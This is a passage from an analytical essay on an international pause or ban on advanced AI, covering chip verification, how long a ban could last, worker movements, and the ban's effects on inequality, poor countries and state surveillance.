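If training the best current model takes 100,000 chips and the number needed falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), training an equally good model would take about 400 chips in five years and about 16 in eight. Sixteen is the most the treaty lets anyone keep without inspection (assuming the chips are comparable). Superintelligence would presumably take more, but inspectors would have to look for sites smaller than Stargate, the Texas site where OpenAI trained Astra.

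If bans on research and large experiments cut g to 1.5, the same fall would take about 22 years. So the length of a pause depends at least as much on controlling ideas as on controlling chips, and ideas are much harder to control. A single invention could also use up years of the margin at once. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

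Hidden chips become a bigger problem the longer a pause in AI development lasts. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. As long as leading models need 100,000 chips, large sites will be hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that even a data centre inside a mountain would need power lines, which are expensive to bury and hard to bury in secret. But a few thousand missing chips that are harmless in the first year of a pause could be enough to break it in the sixth.

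American export controls may also be weakening the bottleneck. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips it designed, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), and experts interviewed for the article expect the restrictions to push China to develop its own advanced chips faster. China still can't make the best chip-printing machines. If it learns to, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to cut off the supply, and a pause will depend on China letting inspectors into its factories.

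Existing models are the weakness that has grown most since Scher and colleagues wrote. They warned that a treaty has to come before anyone trains AI that can automate much of AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Amodei's account of 2026 suggests that such AI is close or already exists. Under a hardwired pause, millions of inference-only chips could be running models good at designing better algorithms. The designers could set these chips to run only approved models, but some other chips would lack that restriction, and people have already downloaded many open-weight models. *The Closing Window* classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments that refuse inspection today can later agree to it.

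Jobs would also remain at risk from existing models during a pause. Rodriguez argues that these models could still transform science, medicine and the economy if development stopped tomorrow.

### Workers as a route to a ban

That threat to jobs might create the political support that a ban lacks. Sterri and Skjelbred point to worker movements as a route to a ban. Workers have an advantage over the researchers who warn of extinction, because people can want to keep their jobs without believing anything about superintelligence. The public is also receptive. According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

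In the first game, suppose that strikes and lost elections reduce a government's payoff from building by 1.5. Building alone is then worth 2.5 and building alongside the rival is worth −0.5, so the government should abstain whatever the rival does, as the workers want. But if the rival has no such movement, its best reply is still to build, and it gets 4 while the workers' country gets 0. This is a realistic worry for Americans, because China allows no independent trade unions. A worker movement could probably get a ban in one democracy, but for the ban to last, its government would also need to reach a deal with Beijing. Beijing's own fear of mass unemployment might help.

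Workers and safety researchers would also want different bans. A law against superintelligence alone would do little for clerks, who need protection from ordinary AI systems already on sale. Companies that use AI would oppose a law broad enough to protect clerks.

The workers with the most leverage are the ones who build AI. If only tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, a strike by a few thousand of them would hurt AI companies more than a march by millions of other people. Some AI workers already support a ban. A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders bill, but many others own shares that would lose most of their value under it. Their leverage is also shrinking as AI takes over more of their work, and it will disappear if AI research becomes fully automated.

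### How long it would have to last

Most of these plans are for a pause. Scher and colleagues would end their treaty once researchers had years of success at making AI do what people intend and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, which might take decades. The hardwired pause would last about ten years. Even if either plan succeeded completely, the world would still get advanced AI afterwards. Only the two bills are meant to be permanent, and a later Congress or Parliament could repeal them.

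A ten-year pause could do a lot for safety. Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether safety researchers need a year or two or many years, but ten years would cover the shorter estimate and might cover the longer one. The pause would affect the long-run distribution of power only if people used the time to change the laws and the ownership of the machines. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could refuse to lift the ban until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. Nobody has said how a government would know it had dealt with these problems, and the leaders who decided might be the same people who held the concentrated power.

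Keeping advanced AI away for good is much harder. Suppose countries have a 10% chance of ever reaching an agreement, and an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year.

| Years it must last | Chance once it is in force | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 8% |
| 50 | 36% | 4% |
| 100 | 13% | 1% |

The 10% and the 2% are guesses, but the yearly risk would have to be below 0.7% for an even chance of lasting a century. The risk might well rise as training got cheaper. If it began at 2% and grew by a twentieth each year, the chance of lasting 50 years would be about 1%.

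An AI ban could be impossible to restore after it collapsed. If someone used the lapse to train a superintelligent model and publish its weights, a new ban would come too late. Countries can often repair other kinds of agreement. If a fishing treaty collapses for a year, for example, the fish may recover and the members can sign another. A 50-year AI ban would also have to survive at least twelve American presidential elections, and each winner would have to decide again that the other side was keeping its word.

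## Power and inequality in a world without advanced AI

Even if an agreement to abandon advanced AI lasted, the world would not stay as it was in 2026. D compares the future with abandonment to the future without it, and inequality could rise or fall a good deal in either. So it's a mistake to compare a world of AI billionaires with today's distribution of wealth.

### Fortunes that outgrow the economy

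Thomas Piketty's argument about wealth doesn't need robots. Write r for the yearly return on wealth and g for the growth rate of the economy. If a family reinvests everything it earns from its fortune, then over n years the fortune grows, relative to the economy, by a factor of

((1 + r)/(1 + g))ⁿ

If the return on a fortune (r) is 5% a year and the economy's growth rate (g) is 1%, the fortune grows 11.5-fold in 50 years and the economy 1.6-fold, so the fortune outgrows the economy about sevenfold. If the economy grows by 3% a year instead, the fortune outgrows it only 2.6-fold. A 40% tax on the return would have nearly the same effect as the faster growth. It would cut r to 3%, and with g still at 1%, the fortune would outgrow the economy 2.7-fold.

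Hardly any family reinvests all its income from wealth, but in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, Piketty (2016) points out that if the return on wealth (r) is 5% and the economy grows at 1% (g), a family can keep pace with the economy by reinvesting a fifth of that income. He also says that r > g creates no inequality by itself, since families that started with equal fortunes could all stay equal. Inequality arises from luck, through good and bad investments, early deaths and large or small families, and a wider gap between r and g makes it larger and more persistent. In simple simulations he cites, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the richest 1%'s share of all wealth from 20–30% to 50–60%, roughly their share in Europe before the First World War.

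Acemoglu and Robinson, Piketty's main critics, tested his theory on income. *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (2015) compares the gap between the return on capital (r) and economic growth (g) with the top 1%'s share of income in up to 28 countries, with some data going back to 1870. A wider gap did not consistently go with a larger share, and in several tests it went with a smaller one. Acemoglu and Robinson think a higher return probably increases inequality, but that laws and politics matter more. The test is a little unfair to Piketty, because his theory is about wealth and the test leaves out some of investors' losses in wars and crashes. But he agrees that the rise in top American incomes since 1980 came mostly from pay and had little to do with r and g.

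Without advanced AI, returns would still fall as capital piles up without enough workers to use it, as Trammell and Patel argue against Piketty. Abandoning advanced AI would therefore preserve a constraint on the growth of fortunes that fully automated production would remove. Faster economic growth from AI would not by itself make fortunes less dominant. If AI raised growth to 25% a year and the return on capital to 30%, a fully reinvested fortune would still grow sevenfold relative to the economy in 50 years.

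### What has reduced inequality before

The historian Walter Scheidel is more pessimistic than Piketty about whether peace and ordinary politics can reduce inequality. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, Scheidel (2017) names four causes of large reductions: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions that seize property, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues. A plague kills workers but leaves the land, so wages rise and rents fall. When a state collapses, everyone may suffer, but the rich have the most to lose. Scheidel thinks the best candidate for a peaceful exception is the fall in inequality in Latin America in the early 2000s, which he calls modest.

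He told the New Statesman (2017) that he found it very hard to see how inequality could fall substantially now, and that automation might widen it further. On his view, giving up advanced AI would remove one cause of rising inequality but do nothing to reduce the inequality that already exists.

The long-run figures mostly support him. Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, finds that inequality in the Western countries with good records has tended to rise for seven centuries, except in the century or so after the Black Death of 1347–52 and from 1914 to the mid-1970s. The Black Death killed about half of Europe's people, and the Gini coefficient for wealth fell from just over 0.7 to about 0.62 in Italy and from 0.75 to 0.61 in Toulouse.

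When plague killed about 35% of the people of northern Italy in 1630, inequality kept rising. By then rich families had protected their estates with entails, legal arrangements that passed most of the property intact to the next generation. Wages didn't rise, because merchants facing Dutch competition moved their money from manufacturing into land and so needed fewer workers. Whether a catastrophe makes a society more equal therefore depends largely on its laws and markets.

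The world wars reduced inequality by destroying property and also by changing taxes. The top rate of American income tax reached 94% in 1944–45, and Alfani quotes the argument that helped to justify such rates, that a state which conscripts labour should conscript capital too. The argument works only if the army needs a great many people. Without advanced AI, armies would probably still need that many, so another world war could reduce inequality again.

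The economist Waldenström doubts that wars, crises or taxes on capital were necessary at all. A century ago, the richest 1% owned between 50% and 70% of private wealth in the Western countries he examined. Their share fell dramatically until the 1970s, and he emphasises that ordinary people were buying homes and building up pensions. Scheidel would answer that it is difficult to separate anything that happened after 1945 from the effects of the war. That is fair for the 1950s, but it explains less well why the top share in Europe has stayed close to its low point for about fifty years since, even as total wealth grew quickly. (In the United States it has gone back up.)

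If Waldenström is right, wealth can spread peacefully through wages, because most people pay for their homes and pensions by working. Giving up advanced AI would preserve this way of building wealth, which people without assets would lose if AI replaced most workers.

### Fewer people and slower growth

Giving up advanced AI would probably also mean slower growth. In many economic models, growth comes from new ideas and new ideas come from people, but women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asks what happens if the world's population shrinks instead of levelling off. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes his two possible futures as an "Expanding Cosmos", where population and living standards both keep rising, and an "Empty Planet", where living standards stop rising while the population dwindles. Jones warns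 that if governments delay too long, even the best policy may not prevent the Empty Planet.

In the simplest version of his model, living standards grow at a rate proportional to the number of people. If population falls by a fraction η each year, growth slows at the same rate, and all future growth adds up to a finite amount:

final living standard / present living standard = e^(g₀/η)

where g₀ is growth per person today. If g₀ and η are both 1%, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as now and never get any richer. The limit is lower if ideas also get harder to find. With the values that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses for this, it is only about 1.8 times.

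That paper also estimates how much technological progress the world might give up by abandoning advanced AI. It assumes that AI first matches human research effort and then multiplies the effective number of researchers about fivefold a year. Ten years of this growth would bring as much technological progress as more than 300 years at the usual pace. The estimate would be much too high if the extra researchers soon had to wait for slow experiments, a possibility the paper also models.

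Stagnation isn't certain without AI, though. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) describes conditions in which technological progress makes up for a falling population. And if only superintelligence were banned, researchers could still use existing systems, so the ban would reduce growth far less than a ban on all AI that can do most human work.

What would slower growth do to inequality? The Chicago Fed notes that Piketty doesn't distinguish between slower productivity growth and slower population growth, and they could have quite different effects. Take productivity first, with a constant population. In a standard model that Piketty uses as an illustration,

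r = θ + γg

where θ measures how impatient people are and γ how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 3% and γ is 2, then a fall in growth from 1% to zero lowers r from 5% to 3%, and the gap between r and g narrows from 4 points to 3. If γ is 0.5, the same slowdown widens the gap from 2.5 points to 3. Piketty calls the effect of slower growth "fundamentally ambiguous". He suspects that slow-growing societies favour people who live off their wealth, partly because old investments need less attention when the economy changes little.

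A shrinking population would make workers scarce, as the Black Death did, and that should raise wages relative to rents. The Black Death also broke up estates, because many Italian and French families divided property among several heirs, but a low birth rate would combine them, since the only child of two only children can inherit from four grandparents. Wages could therefore take a larger share of income while wealth became more concentrated at the top.

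### Poor countries

Slower invention in rich countries would not necessarily stop poor ones from catching up, because they can still copy existing technology. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found in *Converging to Convergence* (2021) that poor countries did not on average grow faster than rich ones in the decades after 1960, but have since about 2000. If a country with a tenth of a rich country's income grows by 3% a year and the rich one by 1%, it catches up in about 117 years. A century without advanced AI could therefore remove most of the income gap between them. However, some of the poorest countries have hardly grown, so this calculation does not apply to them.

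Many supporters of AI think poor countries would lose the most if the world gave it up. In an autumn 2024 essay, Dario Amodei hoped that AI might let developing countries grow by 20% a year. At that rate income rises tenfold in about 13 years, compared with 78 years at 3%. The delay would also mean more deaths, since nearly five million children a year die before the age of five. But most of them die of causes that existing medicine can prevent or treat, and poor countries lack the money, clinics and trained staff to provide it. AI could do some of the staff's work, but existing models can already do part of it, and a ban on superintelligence would leave them in use.

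The opposing argument starts from wages. Poor countries have usually grown richer by selling things that take a lot of labour, such as clothes, because their labour is cheap. Suppose sewing a shirt costs $10 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one. A robot that sews it for $2 replaces the worker in the rich country but leaves the poor country's factory in business. If the robot's cost falls to 50 cents a shirt, the poor country's factory loses its customers too, and the company may as well put the robot near the shops. Trammell and Patel expect something like this across the whole economy. Call centres in the Philippines, which employ well over a million people, could also lose their customers to AI that already exists.

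O'Neill and colleagues say that the AI industry already relies on insecure data work concentrated in the Global South, while a few companies in the Global North take most of the value. Carvalho describes a worse possibility, in which AI companies based mainly in the United States and China absorb industries such as energy and logistics all over the world. These companies could then punish a country by cutting off services its economy needed, with effects similar to those of a national strike.

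A poor country might still gain from advanced AI, because it would also make medicines and machinery cheaper. But the country would need some way to pay for them, and if its workers could no longer earn foreign money, it would depend on its natural resources or on gifts from the owners of AI. If the world gave up advanced AI, catching up would take generations, but the country could still sell its labour.

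### Why organisations get rulers

Even if incomes converged, ordinary people wouldn't necessarily have more say over their governments and employers. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few people. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for democracy but, he thought, wasn't run democratically.

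In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book, Michels traces the rise of permanent leaders to practical problems. Ten thousand members cannot meet regularly, hear a speaker or settle every dispute, so they elect delegates. At first, members controlled the delegates closely. Italian farm workers required their leader to win four-fifths of the vote, and to get every member's signature before negotiating with employers. Some early English unions rotated the job or drew lots for it. As organisations grew, delegates had to understand law, bookkeeping and negotiation, and members could no longer pick one at random. From 1906 the German party ran a school in Berlin to train its officials. Delegates who knew how to do the job became hard to replace, so they stayed in office.

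This process needed no technology beyond the printing press, so there is no reason to expect it to stop in a world without advanced AI. But Michels overstated it by calling it an "iron law". Max Weber, Michels's mentor, objected that leaders can be more revolutionary than their members, so power doesn't always make an organisation conservative (Drochon, *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*). The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset objected that Michels had ruled out democracy by definition, because he treated any separation between leaders and followers as a failure of democracy. Lipset and two colleagues also studied an American printers' union in which two parties competed and members regularly voted their leaders out. Thomas Diefenbach argued in a 2019 article that democratic organisations can stay free of oligarchy altogether, according to a summary by the TSElosophers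 (2020), an academic reading group.

Michels thought that education and competition between rival oligarchies could soften the tendency, and the printers' union suggests that he was right about competition. A more modest claim survives the criticism, which is that large organisations will have leaders with real advantages over everyone else. Those leaders have still needed members to pay dues, strike and vote, but they would need them much less if they had AI to do the work. Abandoning advanced AI would therefore leave leaders less secure in their power than they would be with it, even if organisations still had leaders.

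### Who would run the ban

The ban would need a large organisation to enforce it. Its inspectors would have technical knowledge that few outsiders shared, and much of what they found would be secret. Voters would struggle to tell a true warning about a hidden data centre from an excuse to search a rival's factory. Inspectors have abused their access before. In the 1990s American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, as newspapers reported in 1999. Having American and Chinese inspectors check each other would help, for the reason Michels gave, but it would do little for a country with no inspectors of its own.

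If advanced AI were banned, the governments enforcing the ban might gain more power than the inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report violations, but punishing them is up to governments, above all the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would run the treaty's own council, so a ban could create two classes of state, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

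A ban on training also protects whoever owns the best existing models. Normally a company with a leading model has to keep spending or a competitor overtakes it within months. If nobody may train a better one, its lead lasts as long as the ban. Governments could make the owners license their models at a regulated price, as they do with some utilities. They could also let everyone use the models freely, but then it would be much harder to stop people from misusing or modifying them. Countries that make chips would gain influence too, because existing chips wear out and everyone would need an approved source of new ones.

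The greatest worry about power is surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would have been hopeless, so governments would have had to stop almost every individual who tried, everywhere. To show what this might take, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer when someone acts suspiciously.

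Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now, and he warns that a tyrant could use it. Most of the software it needs would be ordinary AI, which many proposed bans would leave legal. A government that used the system to enforce an AI ban could also use it against strikes, protests and opposition parties. The government would then have much of the power people feared it would get from advanced AI.

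Defenders of a ban reply that training a leading model, unlike making a homemade bomb, can be policed by counting chips and watching large data centres, while leaving everyone else alone. This is a good reply for the early years of a ban.

The reply gets weaker if training a dangerous model comes to need fewer chips. Suppose 100 sites worldwide have at least 100,000 chips, and the number of sites grows tenfold each time that threshold is cut tenfold. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of three a year, inspectors have to watch about 24,000 sites after five years and 650,000 after eight. If it falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, they have to watch about 2,600 after eight. The draft treaty would avoid much of this by gathering the chips in monitored buildings at the start, but it would also monitor researchers. That would affect far fewer people than Bostrom's tags, though it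 would include some who had done nothing more than publish mathematics.

The effect of enforcement on power depends on how long the ban lasts and how much it covers. Governments could probably enforce a ten-year pause by monitoring chips and data centers. If the ban were permanent, they might eventually have to choose between searching homes for computers and letting someone train a banned model.

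### If only some countries abstain

All this assumes that every capable country gives up advanced AI. If only some do, an income gap could open between countries that universal abandonment would avoid. Suppose half the world's people live in countries that build advanced AI and half in countries that refuse it, and both groups start with the same average income. If the builders' economies grow by 10% a year and the others' by 2%, the builders will be on average 4.5 times as rich after 20 years. Even if incomes were equal within each group, the combined Gini coefficient would rise from 0 to 0.32.

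The poorer half of people could end up almost equally well off in the abstaining and building countries, even if average incomes were far apart. Suppose the poorer half gets a fifth of national income in the abstaining countries, as in much of Europe today, but only a twentieth in the building ones, because most income there goes to owners. If average income started at 100 in both, people in the poorer half would have an average of about 59 after 20 years in the abstaining countries and 67 in the building ones. The building countries' elites would have far more to spend than those of the abstaining countries, and could spend it on companies, politicians and weapons in both groups of countries.

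An abstaining country could share in the gains by importing cheap goods made with AI. But its workers would then compete with AI through trade, and it would have to stop the imports to protect their jobs. Buying AI services from abroad would bring more of the benefits but also expose it to the cut-offs that Carvalho describes. Refusing both would leave it poorer and militarily weaker every year. Nuclear weapons might deter an attack for some time, but most countries don't have any.

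The outcome also depends a lot on which countries give up advanced AI. If the United States and China gave it up together and denied chips to everyone else, the result would be almost the same as every country giving it up, for as long as nobody else could make the chips. If the other 190 or so countries gave it up and those two carried on, the leading companies would be little affected. Most governments have no leading AI developers to restrain, so they could only decide whether to let in AI from other countries.
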